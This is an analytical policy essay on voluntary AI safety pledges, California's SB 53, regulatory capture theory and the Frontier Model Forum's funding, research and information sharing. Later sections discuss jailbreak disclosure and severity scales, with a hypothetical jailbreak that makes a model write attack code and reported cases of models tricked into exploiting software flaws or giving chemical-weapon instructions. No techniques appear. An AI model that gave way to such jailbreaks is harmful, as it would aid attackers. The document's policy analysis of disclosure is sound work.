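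Where a pledge falls on this continuum depends on how likely a company is to be caught breaking it and on the penalty if it is. In the earlier example, trust is worth 10, and real care costs a careful company 4 and a careless one 15. Suppose a company can also sign a pledge and break it, and would lose 20 if exposed, including the lost trust. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected penalty is only 4, less than the 10 that trust is worth, so a careless company will sign and break the pledge. If the chance is 60%, the expected penalty rises to 12 and the careless company will not sign. Signing is therefore evidence that a company is careful only when the chance of exposure is above 50%.

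By this standard, audits of the White House commitments were weak. Researchers outside the companies had to rely on published documents, and the only penalty for a low score was bad publicity. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, divides accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. The White House commitments partly provided the first and had no mechanism for the other two. Rost considers voluntary commitments by AI companies the weakest institutional design of six ways of governing AI, but this is one researcher's judgment, which others have yet to replicate.

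Courts could be a greater threat. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. Anthropic has been listed since November. But courts need a definite promise to enforce. They can easily establish whether a company published a framework by February as promised, but could hardly ever find that it had broken a promise to "advance privacy". Companies therefore control how much legal risk they accept by how specifically they word their pledges. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as arguing that even compliance with a future AI law should not protect companies from liability, which would preserve the threat of lawsuits.

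California's legislators turned company pledges into law with SB 53. This made the pledges costly after the fact but did not make them better signals. The law applies to every large developer, even those that made no pledges, so a careless company could not have escaped it by refusing to sign. At most, a company that expected pledges to lead to a law would have had a reason to discourage its whole industry from making them.

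The law more directly affects the promises companies make now, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum of $1 million per violation is small for the biggest companies. Kahn reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Even so, a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. SB 53 allows this, as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company blamed competition, and the timing may be a coincidence, but legislators who make voluntary promises binding should expect some companies to make weaker ones.

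## Regulatory capture and who writes the safety standards

SB 53 lets California fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but lets the developer decide most of what the framework contains. Some critics would call this regulatory capture. Capture differs from trying to prevent a law, because a company that captures regulation may welcome it.

### Why an industry might want rules

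In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mostly for its benefit. He rejected the common view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. The article became the standard reference on capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

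Government subsidies attract new companies that claim a share of the money, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to ask for help in keeping newcomers out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Railways similarly used weight limits to restrict competition from lorries. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found that states set stricter weight limits where railway journeys were short and lorries could take the most business.

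Voters put up with such rules because each loses only a little and would have to spend time learning about the issue. Their difficulty in organising helps an industry avoid a law in the model of forestalling and get one in Stigler's theory.

When Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations as a government economist in the 1970s, he expected businesses to fight costly rules, but some of them feared that the economists would succeed in getting rid of the rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with the example of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down the legal competition. In AI, people who fear a catastrophe could play the part of the Baptists, and large developers that of the bootleggers. If developers do profit from safety rules, that is not evidence for or against the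 risk of a catastrophe.

Regulators can also serve an industry because they know too little about it. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) modelled a legislature that relies on an agency for information about a company. The legislature will demand more if the agency reports that the company could cheaply do more, so the company gains when the agency withholds that information. They found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from regulation that leaves the legislature poorly informed. In the working-paper version, they contrasted this with the view that regulation goes to whichever group would pay the most for it. The legislature's best defence in their model is to reduce how much companies stand to gain from the agency's decisions.

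*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names rapid innovation, a gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that make regulatory capture more likely. It gives AI as a prime example of all three.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can benefit from a rule it must obey if the rule hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with a price war. A company that cuts its prices to drive out a competitor loses money immediately and may never recover it. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, it can profit at once, even if the competitor survives. The paper notes that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company.

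Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on safety staff and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it, and one with $50 million would spend 10%. If the small company's profit margin is below 10%, the law puts it out of business. Suppose all its customers then move to the large company, which keeps a fifth of their $50 million as profit. The large company gains $10 million, pays $5 million to comply, and ends up $5 million better off.

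If the law instead applies only to companies earning more than $500 million, the small company pays nothing and stays in business, so the large one is simply $5 million worse off. A company just above the threshold pays 1% of its revenue, which is unlikely to put it out of business.

The large company needs its competitor to leave the market because the cost in this example is fixed. Salop and Scheffman's strategy is profitable when it raises the price a dominant company can charge by more than it raises that company's average cost. A fixed cost doesn't make an additional customer more expensive to serve, so a competitor that survives has little reason to raise its prices. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* notes that most research on raising rivals' costs has concerned variable costs such as wages.

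A law with a revenue threshold still applies to all large companies, so one that already spends the $5 million voluntarily could gain an edge over large rivals that do not. But $5 million is trivial to a company earning $10 billion, so the edge would be small unless the law imposed more expensive duties, such as long delays before release.

Rules can also burden small companies even when large ones haven't schemed to bring that about. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks closed after the costly Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. Both sets of rules may still benefit the public overall.

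### A test for capture

People who accuse an industry of capture often show only that it had a motive or that it benefited. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this inadequate, because almost any regulation benefits somebody. They ask for three things:

- a definition of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it is wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
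- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with a letter scholars have long quoted. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would come to see things as the railways did. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, though strong evidence of what Olney hoped for, does not show what the commission did.

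Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two directions of capture. Stigler was mostly concerned with the first, in which an industry acquires rules to keep out new competitors. In the second, which they call corrosive capture, an industry weakens the rules or their enforcement to save itself money. They think corrosive capture explains most of the plausible cases of recent decades, and give the federal preemption of state mortgage laws before the 2008 financial crisis as an example of officials weakening rules.

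Rules that keep out competitors mostly harm smaller companies and customers, while corrosive capture, which weakens rules, harms the people those rules would have protected. Capture could produce an AI law that is too strict for a start-up or one that is too weak to prevent a disaster, but evidence for one kind of capture is often evidence against the other.

### Tracing the words

If the Frontier Model Forum shapes regulation, its language should reappear in official texts. The closest match is in the definition of frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit used a slightly altered version of the British government's definition from its 2023 summit. Like the Forum's original definition, the British one refers to a wide variety of tasks and to the capabilities of the most advanced models,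 but it includes models that "match or exceed" those capabilities, not only those that exceed them.

The resemblance suggests that the British definition drew on the Forum's, or that both had a common source. But the change worked against the Forum's members, because it extended the scope to models they were already selling.

American legislators mostly defined frontier models by computing power instead. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. That compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The Forum did not publish its brief on measuring training compute until the following May. SB 53 also does not use the Forum's current definition, which compares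 a new model with those already in wide use.

The idea of a safety framework came more from the Forum's members than from the Forum itself. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, and companies promised frameworks at Seoul in May 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, the Forum published a brief on the components of such frameworks that November. Its brief on thresholds followed in February 2025, after the Seoul signatories had promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk.

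In July 2025, a California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 still used the term "safety and security protocols", whereas the final law refers to a "frontier AI framework". The Forum had used "Frontier AI Frameworks" in the title of a report that June. This might be a sign of influence, but "framework" had been the usual word since Seoul. According to the same analysis, the requirement that developers include capability thresholds in their protocols came from committee amendments based on the report by Newsom's expert group.

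One clause of SB 53 gives the Forum a more direct way to influence the law. According to the legislature's summary, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a framework must cover, among other subjects, how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name the Forum or make its publications binding. But the Forum exists partly to establish such a consensus, and all its members are large developers. If its members agreed on weak practices, a company could cite them to show that its framework was normal for the industry.

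The European code of practice leaves companies less discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria for managing risk. In California, by contrast, the law is still unclear about what would count as a company violating its own framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is too early to know how either set of rules will affect companies' practices or the risks.

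*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the text of New York's RAISE Act as nearly identical to that of California's SB 53, so a company that influenced the California wording would have influenced New York's without having to lobby there.

The Forum also advises the federal government directly. It lists five responses to official requests for comment between September 2024 and March 2026, on subjects such as model misuse, biological risks and the security of AI agents. In June 2026 it testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. US disclosure law does not generally count such comments and testimony as lobbying, so they are consistent with the Forum's statement that it does not lobby. They show that the Forum tries to inform official guidance, but showing that it succeeded would require comparing successive drafts of the guidance with what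 the Forum asked for.

### What California removed

SB 53 allows such a comparison of drafts. According to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in several significant ways "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, and told the state's technology department to make annual recommendations to the legislature instead. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

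The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups, which in July had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Of the changes they won, dropping the audits saved the largest developers money, and raising the threshold helped companies earning between $100 million and $500 million, for which a fixed cost of $5 million would have been 1% to 5% of revenue.

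The loss of a state agency's power to adjust the law may matter more as AI changes. In 2024, a California Assembly committee proposed letting a new state agency update SB 1047's definition of a covered model from 2027. Under SB 53, the legislature must pass another law to update its definition, which gives companies another opportunity to lobby.

| Feature of the rules | Earlier source | Effect on the largest developers |
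|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI includes models that match the most advanced (Seoul) | Resembles the Forum's 2023 definition, but broader | Brought their existing models into scope |
| 10^26 operations (SB 53) | 2023 executive order | Directs the law at them |
| Published safety framework (SB 53) | Anthropic's 2023 policy and the Seoul commitments | Cheap, since most already had one |
| $500 million revenue threshold (SB 53) | Raised from $100 million after opposition | Little direct effect, but spares smaller competitors |
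| No independent audit (SB 53) | Dropped after opposition | Saved them money and scrutiny |

### What policy experts have seen

Much influence on policy happens in private, so comparing texts will miss some of it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Most worked in research or at think tanks and advocacy groups, two had worked as congressional staff, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed them a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

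Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, for example by running workshops for them. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in ten, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. The media and the social or intellectual status of industry figures each came up in seven.

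One expert thought that announcements such as Anthropic's safety policy and the White House commitments essentially set the agenda for regulation. Another said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. A joint safety body produces this kind of consensus, so it may influence a government without asking it for anything. A former congressional staff member suggested that large companies may want regulation to match their existing practices, which would spare them extra spending and force competitors to operate at the same level.

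But most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and most of those who worried about capture expected weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition. Two of them doubted it was happening, and one said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". If training a leading model already costs that much, a few million dollars in compliance costs will not keep a newcomer out.

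Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and showing them a list may have prompted some of their answers. The interviews also took place before any of the state laws passed, so they cannot show whether companies captured those laws. Still, SB 53's later history fits the experts' main fear better than Stigler's, because the bill's opponents removed duties from the largest companies and exempted more of the smaller ones.

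In a later study, researchers at four universities used news coverage of major international AI events to identify 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. They also compared AI companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The catalogue of tactics is useful, but companies can use a tactic and fail, so Carpenter and Moss would still want evidence that the tactics had changed policy.

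### Open models and the word "frontier"

Developers that publish their models' weights have a particular reason to fear rules based on the practices of their closed competitors. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this to other people's copies. A law that made developers responsible for shutting down every copy would therefore cost a closed company little but could make open release impossible. This resembles Salop and Scheffman's product-standard example. A revenue threshold would not help a large company that releases open models.

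SB 53 does not go that far. It requires developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", a phrase also used in the 2023 White House commitments. A developer can comply and then publish its weights. Meta, which was releasing its models openly, agreed to those commitments, so in this case wording the industry had accepted also protected open developers.

Companies that oppose regulation have their own interest in accusing others of capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, including statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* names this tactic in its title. Open developers also lobby for rules that suit them. One expert in the interviews described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act through a very broad exemption for open-source models.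 Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who helped found Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. The objection about capture may still be right, but weakening a law at the request of open developers could also be capture.

Other critics object to the word "frontier". Gina Helfrich called for rejecting the term in the title of a 2024 paper, which Schuett and colleagues cite. An AI ethics researcher raised a concern similar to the complaints about neglected present harms at the Forum's launch, telling Wei and colleagues that the focus on generating text and images lets policymakers ignore uses in policing, surveillance and war. When someone uses a language model for such purposes, the researcher said, its developer can claim to have nothing to do with the problem.

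Carpenter and Moss's test handles this agenda-setting argument badly, because if legislators never consider a rule, there is no earlier draft to compare with the result. The word may also be popular because it is useful. Legislators who want to regulate the most dangerous models without burdening everyone else need a name for those models, and they can still pass separate laws on policing or copyright.

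### Is borrowing from companies capture?

The new laws mostly exempt small companies, which is the simplest reply to the fear of entry barriers. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, SB 53's duties for large developers apply to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five named companies belong to the Forum or are part of a company that does, so the law would be a very poor way for them to burden start-ups. Stigler might not have been surprised by the exemptions, because he also noticed that politics tends to favour small firms within an industry. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

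Defenders also argue that legislators have few alternatives to relying on developers. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise. They recommend that laws begin with broad principles, which developers work out in detail. But they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's, so they want regulators and outside experts to closely oversee how companies comply. Meanwhile, they want governments to urgently build up their own expertise. SB 53 follows the first part of this advice more closely than the rest, because it requires companies to explain their precautions but does not require an official to approve them.

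A powerful regulator might not solve the problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that an industry can capture a central AI regulator without corruption. It also argues that AI threatens the interests of many other groups, such as universities, lawyers, doctors and media companies, which would try to influence the regulator too. Carpenter and Moss accept that groups outside the regulated industry can capture regulation, but reject the idea that capture is inevitable and think good institutions can limit it.

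Whether SB 53 meets their test depends first on how one defines the public interest. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket taking the public interest from statutes that elected politicians have passed. This works for judging how an agency enforces a law, but not for judging whether an industry captured the law itself. A reasonable alternative is to ask whether each duty would reduce the risk of a catastrophe enough to justify its cost.

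By that standard, copying the companies' frameworks was probably not capture. The duty keeps companies from quietly dropping their safety policies, and Carpenter and Moss do not count a benefit to industry as capture when it is a by-product of a rule that serves the public. The higher revenue threshold is also hard to call capture, because it spared companies that were unlikely to be training the most dangerous models.

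The loss of the audits is a better candidate for regulatory capture. Audits would have let the public check whether companies kept their promises, and Illinois's decision to require them a year later suggests that they were practical. The Assembly's analysis links their removal to the bill's opponents, which is good evidence that industry caused the change but weaker evidence of intent, since businesses may sincerely have believed that audits would cost more than they were worth. New York also removed audits during negotiations in which industry was heavily involved. But Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires regulation to move towards the industry's interests "consistently or repeatedly", and Illinois moved the other way with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

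The case against the Forum is much weaker. Official definitions resemble its language in places, and SB 53's reference to industry consensus gives it a chance to influence standards, but there is no clear example of the Forum moving a rule away from the public interest. The Chamber and the trade associations are the groups that demonstrably weakened SB 53.

Even if removing the audits was capture, it was what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which an industry reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. The remedy would be to restore the missing duties, as Illinois did, rather than repeal the law.

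## What the Frontier Model Forum has done since 2023

The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced by the data site Siviq, shows $2 million in membership fees and about $1 million in spending. The Forum hired its first employee, executive director Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and nobody else until March 2024.

The Forum spent a fifth of that first year's total on lawyers and a sixth, $165,105, on advertising. The advertising bill was about twice the wages of all the staff other than Meserole, which fits the charge that the Forum existed to make its members look responsible. But wages were low because the Forum had barely started hiring, and any of its members could spend far more than $165,105 on publicity.

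Revenue reached $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. The increase from the first year's $2 million probably came from Amazon and Meta joining, rather than from each company giving more. Both totals work out at $500,000 per company, with four founders in the first year and six members in fiscal 2025.

If each employee cost $250,000 a year, $3 million would pay for twelve people and nothing else. The Forum therefore depends on its members' experts, who take part in its working groups. Its accounts do not show how many hours these experts contribute, which would measure the companies' effort better than their fees do.

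The member companies control the Frontier Model Forum's board, and each appoints one director. Four of the six directors listed in the annual report have policy or public affairs job titles, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The founders promised an advisory board "over the coming months" in the Forum's *Our purpose*, but more than two years later the annual report listed only the company directors.

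The Forum's spending does not suggest a lobbying group, although its board is made up of policy staff. On its tax return, the Forum stated that it had spent no more than $2,000 on in-house lobbying, and it may have spent nothing. Its members have much larger lobbying budgets. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* puts Meta's spending on lobbying EU institutions at more than €10 million a year, over three times the Forum's revenue. A company that wanted to change a law would have little need for the Forum's staff, though it might still find the Forum's reputation useful.

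### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's largest financial project is the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants that began in late 2023. The money came from the four founding companies, three foundations (Patrick J. McGovern, David and Lucile Packard, and Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long funded AI safety research. The annual report does not separate the companies' contributions from the philanthropists', so the companies' share could be well below $12 million.

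The first round awarded $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025, for a total of a little over $9.2 million. Meserole's letter in the same report gives the total allocated as more than $10 million. The difference may be grants that the Forum made directly, outside the Fund. Recipients may not yet have received all of the money awarded.

The Fund made slow progress. The first grants came in April 2024 and the second round 19 months later. In between, the Meridian Institute, which had been running the Fund, announced it was closing, and the Forum took over running it.

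The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, about practical problems in virus research. A model that can solve such problems might help someone who has read the textbooks but cannot get an experiment to work. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models assist with bacterial weapons, but a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous was still pending when the annual report appeared.

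The Fund is very small compared with the companies' revenue. At its August 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic alone would take in $12 million in a little over an hour and a half. Safety spending would be a fairer comparison, but the companies do not report it on a common basis. A small grant can still pay for a valuable test, such as the virology test. But the Fund is so small that the companies probably do not see the Forum as a main way to pay for safety research.

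### What the Forum publishes

One way to check how the Forum divides its attention is to count its publications. The count below includes every dated issue brief, technical report, research update, public comment and piece of testimony on its publications page as of 10 September 2026. It also includes the jailbreak framework released that autumn and the two news posts that announced and followed up the information-sharing agreement. It excludes other news posts, which mostly concern grants, staff and new members.

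An item counts as policy if the Forum addressed it to a government body. Of the rest, an item counts as operational sharing if it is mainly about how organisations exchange information about risks. Everything else counts as research and methods.

| Year | Research and methods | Operational sharing | Policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from July) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
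| 2025 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 2026 (to November) | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 23 | 4 | 6 | 33 |

Research and methods, broadly defined, make up 70% of the output. Most of these items describe or organise existing practice, and few report new experiments. The count also gives a short brief the same weight as a long technical report.

The Forum's research has become more specific. In 2025, five of the seven items were about safety frameworks in general. These included four technical reports on testing models for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, reducing risks and using outside assessors. In 2026, only one of the eight items was general, a brief on monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Four were about cybersecurity, and the rest covered biological tools, nuclear security and testing models in several languages.

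The reports explain how a framework should work. A company first identifies the ways its models could cause severe harm. It then sets a threshold for each, such as the point at which a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models against those thresholds. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

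The reports mostly don't answer the hardest questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) leaves open what baseline companies should measure a model's risk against and how much risk is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. The Forum thinks the public should help decide how much is acceptable. Leaving these questions open is honest, but it lets a company follow the Forum's guidance and still set its thresholds almost wherever it likes.

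The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. All of these companies except xAI belong to the Forum, which had published its report on outside assessment nearly a year earlier.

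The biological work has come closest to agreement. Experts from the companies and from outside met every two months, and their discussions informed three briefs. One, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biological risk. Another sorts the results of biological tests into those that companies should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts and those they should keep to themselves. An attacker can learn from a test result which model to use and what to ask it, so publishing everything could be dangerous. But the companies also decide which results stay private, including unflattering ones.

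The founders planned to start with a public library of tests and benchmarks, but the Frontier Model Forum's publications page lists no such library. They also promised to support uses of AI against climate change and cancer, but that goal is no longer among the Forum's three stated mandates.

### How members share a vulnerability

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to tell each other about attempts to steal or manipulate models, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

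Before the information-sharing agreement, the Forum drew members' attention to work that other members had already published. It did this when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. This was useful but modest, since researchers at the other companies could have read the publications themselves. The agreement was meant to cover material that a company would not publish.

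Suppose that Anthropic's staff find a way of wording a request that makes Claude write working attack code, and suspect that it will work on other companies' models. The Forum's public documents suggest the following steps:

1. Anthropic decides whether to tell the others. The agreement is voluntary, so it could fix its own model and keep quiet.
2. If it shares the jailbreak, it does so in confidence, under terms that protect trade secrets and are meant to comply with antitrust law.
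3. The other members may use what they receive only for approved safety and security purposes. OpenAI could use the jailbreak to test its own models or train a filter, but not to make a better coding assistant.
4. Each company that finds its own models vulnerable decides what to do about it.
5. The Forum can later turn shared material into guidance or test data for all its members.

The agreement's legal terms are important because regulators could suspect competitors of colluding when they exchange confidential details about their products, and lawyers might otherwise advise a company to say nothing. The Forum spent the year before the announcement working on the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers.

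In its public descriptions, the Forum does not say whether every member receives every warning, how quickly a member must send one, or whether recipients must report back on a fix. Without a deadline, a company could delay a warning until it had fixed its own model, leaving its competitors exposed.

Evidence on how much the members use the agreement is also thin. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* said the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* partly addressed this in February 2026. It said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It also said the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts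 that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

The Frontier Model Forum made a stronger claim in its May 2026 issue brief, which said that the first year of sharing had led to specific improvements at member companies. But the Forum did not name any of the improvements, and neither document gives the number of warnings, the companies that sent them or the time it took to fix anything. The Forum was still planning to extend the arrangement to other AI companies and to governments.

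Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, asked for some of these figures in August 2026. Their *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* asks members to make strong use of the channel and publish how much they use it. The need to keep individual jailbreaks secret does not explain why the Forum has not published totals, because totals would not help an attacker.

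The two researchers also describe problems that a channel between companies cannot fix. Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for outsiders to report security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports on jailbreaks that could help with weapons, but only from people who have signed strict confidentiality agreements. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore not be free to warn the others after reporting it to one. That company could in theory pass the warning on through the Forum, but the researcher could not tell whether it had.

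Developers outside the Forum get no warning. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

A case from June 2026 raises doubts about whether the channel works even between members. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the government imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after Amazon researchers allegedly got past the model's safeguards and had it find and exploit software flaws. Both companies had signed the agreement more than a year earlier. It is not publicly known whether Amazon warned Anthropic through the Forum. Either it did and the warning did not resolve the problem before the government acted, or Amazon bypassed the channel in the kind of case it was built for.

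### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Fable case also exposed a disagreement about how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant concern. After the model returned to the market, Anthropic published a draft severity scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The draft rates a jailbreak by adding up four scores, but a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they don't already have rates 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

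The Forum released its own version in the autumn of 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, covered it on 10 November. Its four categories correspond closely to Anthropic's:

| What the score measures | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many tasks or targets it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
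| How easily someone can turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily an attacker can get hold of it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

So the Forum did not invent the scale, nor was it needed at first to bring competitors together. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic had already worked on its draft with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Forum's main contribution was to widen support. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes endorsements from those four companies and OpenAI, but not from Meta, the Forum's sixth member.

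Barton-Cooper and Gleave had complained that one developer might dismiss a jailbreak that another would give the highest severity rating, and that companies have an incentive to play down failures of their own safeguards. A shared scale makes that harder, provided that outsiders can apply it too. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. But the framework covers only cyberattacks, and it does not require members to publish ratings or fix jailbreaks by a set date.

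### What would have happened without the Forum

The members had already done some of this work alone. Anthropic released its safety framework before the Forum wrote anything on the subject, and OpenAI and Anthropic published reports on misuse of their models. In 2025 the two companies tested each other's models and published the results, without going through the Forum.

The framework reports probably helped latecomers most, because a developer writing its first policy could learn from competitors' experience. The common vocabulary also makes policies easier to compare. The Forum may have improved its members' frameworks, but it is unlikely to be the reason they wrote them, since the Seoul commitments had already given all six members a public deadline.

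The case for the Fund is somewhat better. A single company would have had little reason to pay for a virology test and let its competitors use it. SecureBio might have found the money elsewhere, since several of the Fund's donors are philanthropists who also fund research independently of the Forum. But when four competitors help pay for a test, none can easily dismiss it as a rival's invention.

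Of the Forum's activities, confidential sharing is the one most likely to have depended on it. A company cannot publish a jailbreak that still works, and sending one to a competitor without legal protection would be risky. The six companies could have signed agreements in pairs, but that would have taken 15 agreements instead of one. The other ways of sharing were also narrower. Some developers have private channels to the US government, but these do not necessarily warn other companies. Anthropic's partners on the jailbreak scale came from Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to its models for cyber defence, so Anthropic chose who took part.

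Unfortunately, this is also the work outsiders can verify least. The Forum reviews its cyber publications for dangerous information before releasing them, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*. There are good reasons for this, but it means the public has to take the Forum's word for its most valuable achievement. Because the companies concerned fund the Forum, its word is weak evidence until someone independent can check it.

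| Activity | What existed without the Forum | What the Forum probably added | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on safety frameworks | Members' own frameworks and the Seoul deadline | Shared vocabulary and more detail | Yes |
| AI Safety Fund | Other funders of safety research | A test that competitors paid for together | Partly |
| Jailbreak scale | Anthropic's draft, written with partners | OpenAI's support and public comment | Yes |
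| Confidential sharing | Published reports and separate private contacts | Legal terms covering all six members | Hardly at all |

### Lobbying group, research venture or standards club

The Forum's policy work has stayed at two items a year since 2024, but it became more prominent in 2026. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee on 4 June that the Forum has a policy against lobbying and that the testimony would not advocate specific measures. Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's, rather than create new ones. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could see information that companies voluntarily give the government.

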